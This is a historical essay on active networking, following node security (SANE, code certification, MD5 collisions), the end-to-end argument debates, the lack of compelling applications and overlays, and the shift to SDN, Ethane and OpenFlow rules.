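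In *A Secure Active Network Environment Architecture Realization in SwitchWare*, Alexander, Arbaugh and colleagues distinguish programs that are safe on a single router ("node safe") from programs that are safe for the whole network ("network safe"). They show why it is hard to establish network safety by inspecting a program. Suppose a well-meaning programmer writes a service that reads a packet from one link and sends it out on two others. On one router, this is a useful building block for multicast. If operators install it on every router, packets can multiply without limit until the network collapses. The code is identical in both cases, so an inspector would also have to know where it will run and what the neighbouring routers are running.

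### The retreat to certification

Wetherall had no technical solution, so he fell back on a trusted authority, an equivalent of the IETF. It would examine each new service and sign the code if the service made reasonable use of the network as a whole. Only signed code would run freely on the nodes.

Certification gave up part of the original promise, because a central body would again have to approve an idea before anyone could use it. Wetherall admits that it runs counter to the 1996 vision and would slow change. It also made nodes depend on an outside party, which his protection mechanisms had avoided.

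He still expected the resulting network to change much faster than the Internet, because a certifier only has to decide whether a program is tolerable, while a standards body has to choose one preferred way of doing something. A certifier could approve five rival multicast services without deciding which was best. Some approvals could be automatic, because a program that moves towards a fixed destination and creates no other capsules is safe by most definitions. Several useful services work this way. The review would not have to be perfect, because nodes could confine new or unsigned code to, say, 1% of their resources, or the authority could issue a certificate for a trial period and revoke it if problems appeared.

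The distinction between approving and standardising is a good one, and the 1% rule would have limited the damage from mistakes. But nobody tested the scheme. The ANTS software neither signed code nor checked signatures, and Wetherall left revocation to future research. The interesting programs, such as new forms of multicast, would also have been hard to review, because a reviewer has to predict how a program will behave across a network that no one person controls.

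He kept the other defences because certified code can still contain mistakes. *Safety and Security of Programmable Network Infrastructures* (Alexander, Arbaugh and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes a safe system, which protects against the errors of trusted users, from a secure one, which protects against errors that untrusted users introduce. A signature helps mainly with errors from untrusted users, and a sandbox helps with both kinds.

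Certification would also have exposed a weakness in the fingerprints. Wetherall knew in 1999 that researchers might soon find collisions in MD5, meaning two different inputs with the same fingerprint. He argued that ANTS relied instead on nobody being able to write new code to match an existing fingerprint. He was right about forgery by outsiders. But in 2004 the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues published MD5 collisions, and a dishonest developer can use a collision to prepare a harmless program and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, submit the harmless one for approval and distribute the other.

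Whether this would have worked depends on what the authority signed. A signature on the MD5 fingerprint alone would have been equally valid for both programs. A signature based on a stronger hash function would have exposed the switch if every node checked it against the code it received. The ANTS design never specified which the authority would sign. In Bees, users signed a list of MD5 fingerprints, so a developer could have had a user sign one program's fingerprint and then substituted the other program. Replacing MD5 in ANTS would have meant upgrading every active node.

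### The Secure Active Network Environment

The most thorough attempt at a trustworthy node was the Secure Active Network Environment, or SANE, from the University of Pennsylvania. (It is separate from the 2006 SANE, a design for controlling access within company networks.) Alexander and colleagues began with the point that a sandbox gives no protection if someone has tampered with the operating system beneath it.

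SANE therefore starts its checks when the machine is switched on. A small piece of trusted code in the computer's permanent memory verifies a digital signature on the next layer of software before handing over control. The machine then checks and starts each layer in turn, through the expansion cards and the operating system, up to the software that loads active programs. If a check fails, the machine fetches a signed copy of the damaged part from a memory board or another node and restarts without human help. These checks establish that the software is the version the administrator approved, but not that this version is free of faults.

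Once the node is running, SANE limits programs through the language they are written in, Caml. Like Java, Caml prevents a program from inventing memory addresses. SANE also removes dangerous functions from the libraries available to visiting programs, a technique called module thinning. For instance, Caml's library has a function that can kill any process on the machine, but SANE leaves it out of the version given to visiting programs, so they cannot call it.

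Finally, nodes and users prove their identities to one another with public-key cryptography and agree on a secret key for later messages. Doing this with every router on a path would be slow, and each packet would need a separate proof for each router. SANE can instead share one key along the path, but then a dishonest router could alter packets undetected. As a compromise, the sender can add extra proofs for a few randomly chosen routers without revealing which ones. If a path has ten routers and each packet carries three extra proofs, the next router has about a 30% chance of catching a change made by a dishonest router outside the chosen three.

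Such checks take a lot of computation, so PLAN avoided them for most packets. Hicks and colleagues estimated that authenticating every packet in software would add around 30% to the processing on each node.

SANE's first version left resource management to later work. Two successors supplied much of it. SQoSH let the node enforce shares of network capacity, and RCANE extended the guarantees to processor time and memory. On this basis, Smith and Nettles wrote in 2004 that their node design had addressed all the fundamental problems of security. Two years earlier, Nettles, Hicks and colleagues had called some denial-of-service problems open. The two statements are compatible if the 2004 claim is read as covering only the node. A router that gives each program a fixed share can protect itself from a bouncing capsule, but it has no way to check whether the capsule's route through the network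 makes sense.

That unsolved problem does not by itself explain why operators stayed away. The Internet spread without a good defence against flooding, and its operators put up with attacks such as Smurf because they and their customers needed the network. Active networking would have exposed them to a further risk for the benefit of strangers, and an operator who wanted a programmable router could avoid most of that risk by loading only code they had chosen.

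## The case that programs did not belong inside the network

Some network designers doubted that routers should run application programs at all, even fast and safe ones. They appealed to the end-to-end argument, which Saltzer, Reed and Clark set out in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), long before anyone proposed active networks. In 1998 the same three applied it to active networking. They did not reject active networking, but they asked for a kind of example they had not yet seen.

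### The careful file transfer

Their main example in 1984 is a program that copies a file from computer A's disk to computer B's. The half of the program on A reads the file, and the network software splits it into packets and sends them. On B, the network software unpacks the data and the other half of the program writes it to disk. The copy can go wrong in five ways. The disk may return bad data, software on either machine may copy the data incorrectly, a processor or memory chip may have a momentary fault, the network may lose or alter packets, and either machine may crash partway through.

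Even if the network guaranteed that every packet arrived intact, it could not guarantee a correct copy, because the program would still have to guard against the other four dangers. A single check at the end covers all five. The program on B reads the finished file back from its own disk, computes a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and sends it to A. If it differs from the checksum of the original, the program starts again. With this check, the network's reliability affects only how often the program has to retry.

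In general, if a function can work completely and correctly "only with the knowledge and help of the application" at the endpoints, the network cannot provide it by itself. An incomplete version inside the network may still be worth having because it improves performance.

Saltzer and colleagues also describe a failure at MIT, where gateways joined several local networks. The gateways checked each packet as it crossed a link, but not while it sat in a gateway's memory. Programmers knew about the checks and assumed their transfers were safe. Then one gateway began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Many source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and their owners had to compare the damaged files with old listings by hand.

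### Why the network need not be dumb

The principle is overstated when people summarise it, as they often do, as a demand for a dumb network. Fred Baker, a former chair of the IETF, objected in a discussion reported in the IETF Journal's *Internet Society Panel* that the Internet has never been truly dumb. An application supplies an address, and the network has to find a route to it.

The 1984 paper also leaves room for reliability measures inside the network. In its example, a network loses one packet in every hundred. If losses are independent and the program checks only the whole file, a file of 100 packets arrives complete about 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets does so about once in 23,000 attempts. Some earlier checking is clearly worthwhile, but the argument does not settle whether the network or the application should do it. Checking in the network may be quicker, but it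 imposes overhead even on applications that do not want it.

The right answer can differ even for the same kind of data, such as speech. In a live telephone call, a slightly damaged packet is better than a late one, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word. For a recorded message, a short delay does no harm and accuracy matters more. Saltzer and colleagues therefore called their principle a guideline and "not an absolute rule". Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, notes that designers who follow the principle often end up with a simple network, although the principle does not require one.

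The slogan has some basis in what the three wrote later. In 1998 they praised "stupid networks" because nobody can foresee which applications people will want. They argued that if the Internet's designers had optimised it for connections like telephone calls, it would never have allowed the experiments that led to the World Wide Web. David Clark, one of the three, wrote in *Designs for an Internet* (2017) that the argument was at first about correct operation, and that later writings made more of keeping the network general. Active networking mostly fits the argument about correct operation, because a capsule brings the application's knowledge into the router, but it is harder to reconcile with the argument for generality.

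### The 1998 comment on active networks

In *Active Networking and End-To-End Arguments*, Reed, Saltzer and Clark start from a strict form of the end-to-end principle: a network layer should carry out a function only if everyone who uses the layer needs it and the layer can carry it out completely. Most active services would fail this test. For example, few people need routers to merge pictures from remote sensors.

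But the three also argue that the principle concerns who provides the code more than which machine runs it. If an application can program the network, the application's designer can put off decisions that the network's designers would otherwise make for everyone. The code may run deep inside the network and still belong to the application. In this respect, active networking fits the end-to-end argument well.

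Their worry is that independent users share the network. They want it to meet two goals, which can conflict:

- Application autonomy means that each application can organise the network's resources for its own purposes.
- Network transparency means that the shared network offers only broadly useful services, along with workable ways to share resources and resolve conflicts over them. A designer must be able to predict, to some extent, how such a network will behave.

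Programmability increases autonomy but may reduce transparency. When users can make more complicated requests of the network, they can also affect one another in more complicated ways.

The comment illustrates this with priorities. When routers only store packets and forward them, users affect one another mainly through delay, which engineers can predict with fairly simple mathematics. In the simplest model, if packets arrive at random at an average of 900 a second and the link can send 1,000 a second, the average delay is 10 milliseconds. Fixed priorities make the calculation only a little harder. But if packets can change their own priority on the way, for instance by raising it whenever they meet a long queue, one user's packets react to queues that other users' packets caused, and those packets react in turn. Reed and colleagues warn that such behaviour may be impossible to model, and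 compare it to Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules for switching squares on and off produce complex patterns.

This unpredictability would affect everyone, including people who never ran a program in the network. The designer of an ordinary telephone application, for example, could no longer estimate how long packets would take. The three concluded that "wrong active enhancements are likely to be worse than none at all". They wanted designers to restrict network programs until others could predict the interactions. They had seen no practical, high-impact example of a programming interface simple enough to allow such predictions. Until someone produced one, they suggested classifying active networks that meet the test as "theoretical".

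The comment contains no measurements, and the Game of Life shows only that simple rules can have complex results. Wetherall's bouncing capsule is better evidence, because it can overload a link while looking like ordinary forwarding at each router. PLAN and SNAP limited the work that one packet could cause, but that did not make the combined behaviour of many users' programs predictable. Capsules give applications more autonomy than the other form of active networking does, and they pose a greater risk to transparency.

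### Two replies from active networking researchers

Bhattacharjee, Calvert and Zegura had already argued in *Active Networking and the End-to-End Argument* that the two ideas were compatible. In their view, a well-designed active network offers all users one general interface, which lets them choose the services they need more precisely. The interface has to be built only once, and after that each service adds overhead only for the applications that use it.

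They also held that some functions depend on information that endpoints lack. Moors cites them for the example of congestion. An endpoint may have a preferred way to adapt, but the information about when and where to adapt is in the network. The sender of a video can tell which frames matter most, but the queue that is filling up is at the router. Similarly, Wetherall found that capsules in ANTS were most useful for new forms of routing, such as multicast, that use information inside the network.

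Bhattacharjee and colleagues treated the placement of a function as a trade-off that engineers can calculate. Let p be the probability that the network can perform a service, T_N the delay when it does, and T_E the delay when the endpoints have to do the job after all. The average delay of the combined design is then:

T_C = (1 − p) × T_E + p × T_N

The combined design is worth having if T_C is smaller than the delay of a design that uses only endpoints. They applied the formula to a multicast packet that one receiver has missed. Active routers keep copies of recent packets and can resend them, but if no router on the way has a copy, the request goes all the way to the source. When every leg in their model is 10 hops long, T_N is 42 hops and T_E is 80, while the endpoint-only design takes 70. The routers therefore speed up recovery if they can supply the missing packet more than about 26%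 of the time, and slow it down if they succeed less often.

Saltzer and colleagues applied the same sort of reasoning to retransmission in 1984, and it shows that the principle does not rule out help from routers. It does not address the objection about transparency, however, because the formula covers a single service, and Reed and colleagues were worried about what happens when many services share the same routers.

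The team of Partridge, Strayer, Schwartz and Jackson at BBN, the company behind Smart Packets, took a position between the two. According to the summary in *Commentaries on “Active networking and end-to-end arguments”* (Chen and Jackson, 1998), they held that end-to-end arguments count against active networking in the Internet layer but support it in all other layers, except perhaps the transport layer. The Internet layer is the common packet service that all traffic uses. The transport layer is the software on the endpoints, such as TCP, that manages each conversation.

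This division makes sense if the aim is to protect transparency. Everyone depends on the Internet layer, while a program in a web cache mostly affects the people who use that cache. Moors, citing the BBN commentary, links the trouble with the transport layer to congestion control. The Internet relies on TCP to slow senders down when links are full, so letting applications replace TCP is risky. The BBN position still counted against the capsule model, because ANTS put its programs in the Internet layer.

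### Endpoints that do not cooperate

In a footnote, Reed and colleagues list two situations in which following the end-to-end argument does more harm than good. The first is when keeping a function out of the network is inefficient. For example, servers outside the network could relay a multicast stream to one another, but giving routers some of the work seems much more effective. The second is when endpoints are "not in a position to cooperate".

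Their example of the latter is Kerberos, a system computers use to prove their identities to one another. Version 4 left application programmers to stop attackers from recording a valid message and sending it again later. The programmers were willing, but few understood how to do this correctly, so version 5 moved the protection into the shared software beneath the applications. Elsewhere in the comment, the three mention endpoints that might be unwilling to cooperate. Politicians wanted Internet providers to filter out material unsuitable for children, and the FBI wanted copies of certain data streams for wiretapping. They say only that these "may be" examples, and they criticise some of the proposals for ignoring end-to-end arguments altogether.

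Filtering falls under this exception because the end-to-end argument depends on the endpoints' cooperation as well as their knowledge. In the file transfer, both computers need an intact copy, so both will run the check. An attacker has no reason to help anyone detect the attack. The 1984 paper already included a similar case. It recommends that applications encrypt their own data, but it accepts that a network might also encrypt all traffic to stop a misbehaving user or program from leaking information. Moors describes a similar practice in the armed forces, which encrypt the links between commercial computers that they do not trust to keep secrets. In his view, where a function belongs depends on who is responsible for it and whether they can trust others to carry it out.

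But the receiver is also an endpoint, and it usually wants the protection. It could often filter the traffic itself, and under the end-to-end argument the job would belong there. However, some attacks work by volume, and Wetherall and Tennenhouse point out that switches have to stop these floods inside the network because the damage is done once the traffic reaches its target. A company may also want to filter earlier because it is responsible for thousands of machines and doesn't trust each user to set up a filter properly.

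Clark points out that a sender who wants a service can address packets to the device that provides it and include whatever information the device needs. A hostile sender will do neither, so a firewall must stand where packets cannot avoid it and filter them by fields that serve other purposes, which makes its decisions crude.

The footnote's exception for cost could help justify capsules, since multicast was one of their best uses. The exception for uncooperative endpoints could do little to justify them, because the sender chooses a capsule's program.

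### Whether the argument stopped active networking

The end-to-end argument gave critics a respectable reason to oppose active networking, but there is little sign that it kept the technology out of use. Saltzer, Reed and Clark, who formulated the argument, had asked engineers to judge each proposal separately. In *Protocols breaking the end-to-end argument*, Reed (2009) recalls that some people thought active networking had made the argument "obsolete". He attributes this view to a misunderstanding of what the three had meant.

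Wetherall and Tennenhouse remember much controversy over putting complex functions into the network, but they now find the early debates about the end-to-end argument "quaint". They say adoption stalled because no use drove it, and they name no manufacturer or operator that wanted active networking but turned it down on principle. Their advice is now close to that of the 1998 comment. They would run functions as near the edge as feasible and keep in the core only those that need information from it.

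The principle also did not stop people from buying firewalls and address translators, which broke with it more openly than most active services would have. These devices spread so widely that an article on CircleID calls the transparent network "largely an historical notion". The principle may have had more influence on researchers and standards bodies, whose support a new kind of router would have needed, but its effect on them is hard to separate from that of their worries about security and speed.

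The 1998 comment did better at predicting which kind of programmability would last. It called for carefully restricted programs, and two decades later Wetherall and Tennenhouse expected "constrained forms of programmability" to play a growing role. Even this is weak evidence for the end-to-end argument, because engineers also had to restrict programs to make them run at hardware speed.

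## The case that nobody had a pressing reason to deploy it

Several of the people who built active networks came to think that the field had never found a use that anyone urgently needed. Feamster and colleagues similarly count the lack of an immediately compelling problem and of a clear path to deployment among the biggest obstacles active networking faced. They also suspect that DARPA's funding, which came well before any near-term use, made other researchers more sceptical.

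### The applications on offer

Most of the proposed applications were multicast, caching, merging sensor data, or quality of service, which means treating each application's packets as suits it best. Gribble's notes from a DARPA meeting, *ARPA Workshop on Active Networks* (1998), record one of the more inventive ideas. John Guttag of MIT described an online auction in which routers near the bidders would store the state of the bidding and reject irrelevant bids, so the auctioneer would not have to.

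At the same meeting, participants brainstormed applications, and members of one new project asked which to try. Participants also discussed what would persuade industry, and thought an application would have to become about ten times faster, more capable or quicker to bring to market.

The laboratory gains were smaller than that. In the two-receiver video test by Calvert and colleagues, the larger gain was two- to threefold. *Composable Active Network Elements* (Zegura and Calvert, 2000) describes another test from the same group, with one active router in front of a 2 Mbps link. A video source sent 725 kbps on average, and the group varied the competing traffic between 1,000 and 2,000 kbps. In MPEG video, some frames are complete pictures and the rest cannot be decoded without them. When the queue filled, the active router could discard dependent frames to make room for complete ones.

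On average, the link in this test is full only when the competing traffic exceeds 1,275 kbps. Below that level, the router has little to discard, so discarding intelligently helps little. Above it, the operator could instead install a faster link, which would help every application and need no new software. The viewer gets the better picture, while the router's owner bears the expense and the risk. A measurable gain can therefore give the owner no reason to buy anything.

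Zegura and Calvert's own project began with this doubt. In 1995, Ellen Zegura heard a talk on active networking and said it looked cool. Ken Calvert replied, "But what is it good for?"

### What the funding encouraged

DARPA's programme emphasised demonstrations and getting different projects' systems to work together, which took a lot of development. By May 2000, Zegura and Calvert's group had built part of a node operating system, defined several small languages and worked heavily on a joint demonstration, none of which it had planned. It had not built the wide-area test network or some of the applications that it had planned.

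Other groups reported much the same. Smith (2000), in *SwitchWare Lessons Learned*, told the same meeting that active applications were hard and that his project had not demonstrated convincing ones. Smith (2009) still said the work had needed more focus on applications. Lepreau (2001), in *Janos Project*, counted eleven software releases by his Utah group in one year and listed "under-emphasis on applications" as a mistake. He also quoted Sandy Murphy's remark from the day before: "We had a little bit of a problem with applications."

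These people were reporting to their sponsor and had good reason to sound successful, so their admissions are good evidence that convincing applications were missing, though not of why. The researchers may have been too busy building platforms to look for applications, or they may have looked when there was little to find. Zegura and Calvert's account fits the first explanation better, while Lepreau, discussed below, leaned towards the second.

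Feamster and colleagues say only that the funding push "may have" contributed to a scepticism that was often healthy but sometimes close to hostile. They report that critics in the following decade similarly objected that governments were paying for large experimental networks, such as GENI in the United States, when nobody had well-conceived ideas for using them.

### Wetherall's reply

Wetherall argued in 1999 that active networking had no "killer app" and would never have one. A killer app is an application so valuable that people buy the whole platform to get it. If one application turned out to be that valuable, manufacturers could build support for it into ordinary routers. An extensible system is useful because of what people will want later, so its advantages "accrue over time". He compared active networks to extensible operating systems, databases and programming languages, which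 nobody justifies by a single program.

He did have examples, including five services of his own and other researchers' use of ANTS for an auction, reliable multicast and a packet cache. He also listed proposals for which capsules could provide an equivalent. Internet engineers had taken these proposals seriously, but introducing them was hard because it meant changing many routers. One was explicit congestion notification, in which a router marks packets to warn of congestion. Another was anycast, which delivers a packet to any one of several machines offering the same service. Engineers had also had to choose IPv6's design without trying the candidates under real conditions, and an active network would have let them experiment first.

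Lepreau agreed that active networking lacked a killer app "by definition", because its interest lay in the range of possible protocols rather than in any one of them. He still called the lack of one active networking's biggest problem, and his group looked for an application in which people needed the variety itself.

Lepreau's group chose to work on censorship. Freenet ran on its users' own computers and let them publish documents that nobody could easily remove, but a censor who learned to recognise its traffic could block it. The group modified Freenet so that two neighbouring machines could exchange code for a new protocol and switch to it after any message. One sample protocol looked vaguely like web traffic, another moved to a different port after every message, and a third split each message and sent the pieces through different ports. Anyone could write more protocols, so a censor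 could never know what share of them he had found.

This was a good answer to those who asked for a use that required programmability. But it did not help sell active routers, because the programs ran on Freenet users' machines. Lepreau saw this as an advantage, since his group did not have to modify the Internet's routers.

### The discussion in 1999

Wetherall presented his results in December 1999 at a leading operating systems conference. The audience was not persuaded, according to Stratford in *Networking (I)*, the conference's summary of the session.

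Jeff Mogul of Compaq objected that capsules ran best at the edges of the network, where a processor has many cycles for each packet, but the applications seemed to belong in the core. Wetherall answered that the applications also worked at the edges, and that some simple ones, such as congestion notification, were possible in the core.

A rough calculation for multicast supports Wetherall. Suppose 1,000 people behind 20 edge routers want the same video. Without multicast, the source sends 1,000 copies. If only the edge routers can make copies, it sends 20, and if every router can, it sends one. Copying at the edge routers alone cuts the number the source sends by 98%. But an ordinary server next to each edge router could make the same copies, which weakens the case for putting the program in the router.

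David Cheriton of Stanford pointed out that manufacturers were moving packet forwarding into specialised chips, so a router would have to pass active packets to a processor outside the fast path. He asked why a packet that had left that path still had to be processed near the router.

Ken Birman of Cornell was blunter, saying that he had yet to see one good reason for using active networks and that it was time to ask whether they would ever come to anything. Wetherall replied that old, still unsolved problems such as multicast were reason enough. Birman asked whether those problems really needed active networks. Wetherall said that fast deployment absolutely did, and predicted that the field would succeed but that "it won't be called 'active networks' any more".

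Multicast was an unfortunate example because routers already supported it, as Cheriton and Timothy Roscoe of the telephone company Sprint both pointed out. Internet providers had switched it off because they feared for the reliability of their networks and had trouble managing the resources it used. Roscoe said they offered it only in special circumstances. Wetherall objected that even people who wanted multicast could not use the existing version, and that it would be great if they could deploy their own.

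That may have been true, but the providers' behaviour is strong evidence against the claim that slow deployment was the main obstacle. Multicast had already been standardised and its code was on the routers, but the providers still did not want to run it. A capsule version would have used the same links and raised the same worries, so a provider that had disabled multicast had good reason to refuse the capsule version too.

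Roscoe then asked how a provider would charge for the resources that programs used. Wetherall admitted he had not considered billing and would look at it once he had solved the other problems, though he thought everything could be tied to bandwidth and packet rates.

### Who would have paid while the benefits built up

The billing question shows the weakness in Wetherall's reply. A company that buys an extensible database has a working database from the first day and can wait for the extensions. An operator that bought an active router in 1999 got packet forwarding, which its old router already did, probably faster. Any further benefit depended on services that hardly anyone had written, many of which also required other operators to buy active routers.

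Calvert and colleagues named three groups that stood to gain from active networking. Researchers would get a realistic place to experiment and users would get services tailored to their applications, but researchers did not run commercial networks and users did not own the routers. Network providers did own the routers and could charge extra for new services, but in 1999 nobody had worked out how to bill for them, and a provider could hardly sell a service across other companies' networks until those companies took part.

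Wetherall understood the problem of going first, at least for other technologies. He observed that IPv6 was spreading slowly because a network gained little from it until nearly everyone had it. Address translators, which let many computers share a few Internet addresses, were spreading fast because a network could install one by itself and benefit immediately. Capsules could change a whole path at once, which he rightly counted as a strength, but only after somebody had put active nodes along the path. (A company that places an enforcement layer around its own AI agents is closer to the buyer of an address translator, since it can begin alone.)

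Feamster and colleagues find the uses proposed in the 1990s "remarkably similar" to those that later motivated SDN, so it is not quite accurate to say that active networking had no compelling use. It lacked a customer who felt one of those needs urgently and also controlled enough equipment to act on it. For SDN, such customers were the owners of large data centres, who wanted to cut costs. Wetherall and Tennenhouse now write that programmability is "not the goal per se" but a tool for meeting other needs, a much more modest position than Wetherall took in 1999.

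### The way around the network

People who wanted new network services could instead build an overlay network, which needed no permission from router makers or Internet providers. An overlay is a set of computers that relay traffic to one another across the existing Internet. The sender puts its packet inside an ordinary packet addressed to the first relay. The relay unwraps it, decides where it should go next, and wraps it again for that destination. The routers in between forward these packets like any other traffic.

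Early overlays, such as the Mbone for multicast and the 6bone for IPv6, consisted of dedicated machines, and their builders hoped to encourage the adoption of these new protocols in the network itself. Then file-sharing systems such as Napster and Gnutella showed that anyone's PC could join an overlay if its owner installed a program. Researchers returned to overlays as a way of improving the Internet. In Resilient Overlay Networks, for instance, a small group of computers quickly routes around failures.

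Some of this work had started out as active networking. At the 1998 workshop, Tom Anderson of the University of Washington wanted to find out whether packets from A to B would sometimes do better going through a third point, X, than taking the direct route. He presented this as an application for active networks, but it only needs a cooperative computer at X.

Four years later, Anderson helped to found PlanetLab, a worldwide collection of servers on which researchers could run experimental services. His co-authors on its founding paper, *A Blueprint for Introducing Disruptive Technology into the Internet*, included Roscoe, who had left Sprint for Intel, and Peterson. The paper proposed that PlanetLab serve both researchers who develop services and clients who use them, with each service running continuously on a "slice" of the machines' resources. Notes from a class at the University of Washington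 in autumn 2002 summarise the economics of such an overlay as "ignore ISPs and put out apps".

Feamster and colleagues point out that PlanetLab was a form of active networking, close to the programmable switch model. But it used servers instead of routers and gave programmers ordinary Linux instead of a new language. Intel donated equipment for the first 100 machines, and research institutions housed them. Those institutions let researchers they did not know run code on the machines, even though the experiments often sent potentially disruptive packets into the Internet. A university could unplug its PlanetLab server, but active networking had asked operators to take a similar risk with the routers that carried all their customers' traffic.

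PlanetLab's introductory slides list services for distributing large files, looking up Internet names and detecting network faults. None of these was a killer app, yet Anderson and Roscoe called PlanetLab "enormously successful" as a testbed in *Learning from PlanetLab*. Wetherall was therefore right that a general platform can spread without a killer app. A platform spreads more easily when joining is cheap and the people who join are the ones who want to use it, as was true of PlanetLab's researchers.

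Other systems also served commercial demand. Content delivery networks such as Akamai, founded in 1998, placed their own servers close to readers and charged website publishers. They met much of the need for caching and for sending popular material to large audiences, and they avoided Roscoe's billing problem because the publisher paid one company for the whole service. Peer-to-peer systems distributed files using the users' own computers and connections.

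Overlays could not replace every function of an active network. A relay has no access to the queue length in a router between it and the next relay, and it may send two copies of a stream over the same link. Wetherall and Tennenhouse note that routers do not report conditions inside the network directly, so engineers still estimate them with workarounds such as traceroute, which infers a packet's route.

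Overlays also left the routers beneath them unchanged. In 2005, Anderson, Peterson and colleagues argued in *Overcoming the internet impasse through virtualization* that providers and router makers could no longer be expected to adopt a new design just because it had done well on a testbed. They thought this might have been realistic in the Internet's early days, but now many providers would all have to agree on any change to the architecture. They also argued, as Wang summarises in *lecture 16* of a course on software-defined networking, that agreement would remove the competitive advantage of innovating. A provider that paid to develop a better network would have had to persuade its rivals to install it too, and could then no longer use it to win customers from them.

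## The case that programmability succeeded once operators controlled it

Some researchers built overlays, while others found ways to change how commercial networks themselves behaved. By 2019, Wetherall and Tennenhouse, the founders of active networking, thought the field had come close to their goal by other means. They describe switches that operators can redefine in a high-level programming language as "exactly the kind of outcome active networks sought to achieve".

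Casado, McKeown and Shenker (2019), in *From Ethane to SDN and Beyond*, argue that the revolutionary part of SDN was "who is in charge". Equipment makers used to decide which functions a network supported, and SDN let network owners and operators decide instead. If they are right, active networking may have offered control to the wrong people, because capsules gave it to senders, who did not own the routers.

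All these authors know the history well, but they had some stake in it and so had reason to see it as a success. Casado, McKeown and Shenker had founded Nicira to sell SDN products, and VMware now sells the descendant of Nicira's main product. In 2019 Tennenhouse worked at VMware, and Wetherall worked at Google, an early user of SDN.

### Moving decisions out of the router

In a traditional router, the control plane is software on a small processor inside the machine. It exchanges messages with neighbouring routers and uses those messages to work out the forwarding table. In the early 2000s, Internet providers wanted to steer traffic away from busy links, but routing protocols let them do so only indirectly, for example by changing the weight that routers gave to a link. Feamster and colleagues recount that router makers had by then moved forwarding into hardware, separate from the control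 software, and that an ordinary server often had far more memory and processing power than the control processor of a router only a year or two older. It therefore made sense to let a server make the routing decisions for many routers.

The IETF standardised an interface for this called ForCES (Forwarding and Control Element Separation). A separate controller could write entries directly into a router's forwarding table, so the router would need no control software of its own. The major router makers did not adopt it. They had little incentive to, because an open interface could let new competitors into their market. The failure of ForCES shows that a design could give operators the control they wanted and still fail if it depended on the router makers' cooperation.

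The Routing Control Platform, which came out of work at AT&T, avoided this dependence by reusing a protocol that routers already supported. Routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. A central server can gather this information, choose a route for each router and announce it over BGP, and the router will add it to its routing table as if another router had sent it. AT&T ran such a system in its backbone to offer extra services to customers with private networks.

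But BGP only describes routes to blocks of destination addresses, so the server could not use it to make a router drop packets from one particular sender or treat web traffic differently from email.

Critics of both designs worried that a controller might fail while the routers it directed kept running, and argued that control and forwarding belonged in one machine so that they would fail together. Feamster and colleagues reply that conventional routers no longer worked this way either, since their control software could crash while the forwarding hardware kept running. Designers dealt with the risk by running backup servers that received the same information and computed the same routes.

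### One controller for a company's network

Casado, Garfinkel and colleagues (2006) at Stanford and Berkeley then applied central control to security. *SANE* proposed a company network in which a newly connected computer can reach only the controller. To contact a server, the computer has to ask the controller for permission. If a policy such as "Alice can access http server foo" allows the request, the controller works out a path and sends it back as a list of switches, encrypted in layers. The computer attaches this list to every packet, and each switch can decrypt only its own layer, which contains the next hop.

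A SANE packet therefore carries instructions to the switches, much as a capsule does, but the company's controller writes them and the sender cannot replace them.

The 2006 paper argued that companies could adopt such a design quickly because replacing an entire network at once was "not uncommon". A year later, several of the same researchers called requiring this a significant obstacle. Their next system, *Ethane* (Casado, Freedman and colleagues, 2007), needed no changes to users' computers, and a company could add Ethane switches one at a time alongside its old ones.

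Ethane also took the instructions out of the packet and put them in the switches. Suppose a laptop opens a connection to a printer. The nearest switch finds no entry for this traffic in its table, so it sends the first packet to the controller. The controller knows which user and machine the packet came from, because both had to register and log in. It compares the request with rules such as "VoIP phones are not allowed to communicate with laptops". If the rules permit the connection, the controller picks a path and adds an entry to every switch along it. Later packets follow those entries and never reach the controller. (An enforcement layer that holds an agent's tool call until a policy allows it works in a similar way.)

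Ethane ran in Stanford's computer science department for over four months and managed more than 300 machines. The researchers had counted about 2,000 switches and routers on campus, which took over 200 people to run, and had identified 137 policies the network was supposed to enforce. They concluded that one processor could make the decisions for all campus traffic, replacing the 2,000 processors in the switches.

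This was possible because the controller handled only one packet per connection. Early results suggested that a cheap desktop PC could approve over 10,000 new connections a second. At that rate, even a 1 GHz processor has 100,000 cycles for each decision, compared with the 250 cycles per packet it would have had in a fast 1999 router. Ethane avoided active networking's speed problem by running its program on few packets and handling the rest with simple tables.

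Casado, McKeown and Shenker took the idea to the equipment makers. They recall that their hosts at Cisco, the largest, "went red in the face with anger" and told them it could never work.

### What an OpenFlow rule does

McKeown, Anderson and colleagues (2008) turned Ethane's switch into a general proposal in *OpenFlow*. The group included all four people who had argued in 2005 that providers and router makers would no longer adopt a new design on its merits. The group now thought the big makers were very unlikely to open their machines to outside programs soon, so it asked for something much smaller.

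Most switches already contained a fast table for jobs such as blocking traffic and translating addresses. The tables differed between makers but shared many functions. OpenFlow is a protocol that lets an outside controller add and remove entries in such a table. Makers could keep the rest of the switch secret, and the OpenFlow proposal lists consistency with "vendors' need for closed platforms" among its goals.

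An OpenFlow rule has four parts. The pattern specifies which packets the rule applies to, the action specifies what to do with them, the counter records how many have matched, and the priority determines which rule applies if several match. The following table blocks the computer with address 10.0.0.7 and forwards everything else. Port 2 leads to the company's servers, whose addresses begin with 10.0.1, and port 1 leads to the Internet.

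| Priority | Pattern | Action | Packets counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Source is 10.0.0.7 | Drop | 2 |
| 200 | Destination begins with 10.0.1 | Forward to port 2 | 2 |
| 100 | Any packet | Forward to port 1 | 1 |

The counters show the result after five packets. The blocked computer sent two packets to a server. Both matched all three rules, so the switch applied the highest-priority rule and dropped them. Another computer, 10.0.0.8, sent two packets to the same server. They matched the lower two rules and left through port 2. Its third packet, to an outside website, matched only the last rule. If the first two rules swapped priorities, the blocked computer could reach the servers again.

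Someone could evade this block by changing the computer's address. Ethane's own rule for a misbehaving machine therefore matched both its network card's address and the socket it was plugged into.

The controller can install rules when the first packet of a connection arrives, as in Ethane, or in advance. Depending on the rules, the same switch can act as a router, a simple firewall or an address translator. But it can't do everything a middlebox does, because the patterns cover only header fields, of which the original design had ten. A rule could not, for example, look for a suspicious phrase in an email.

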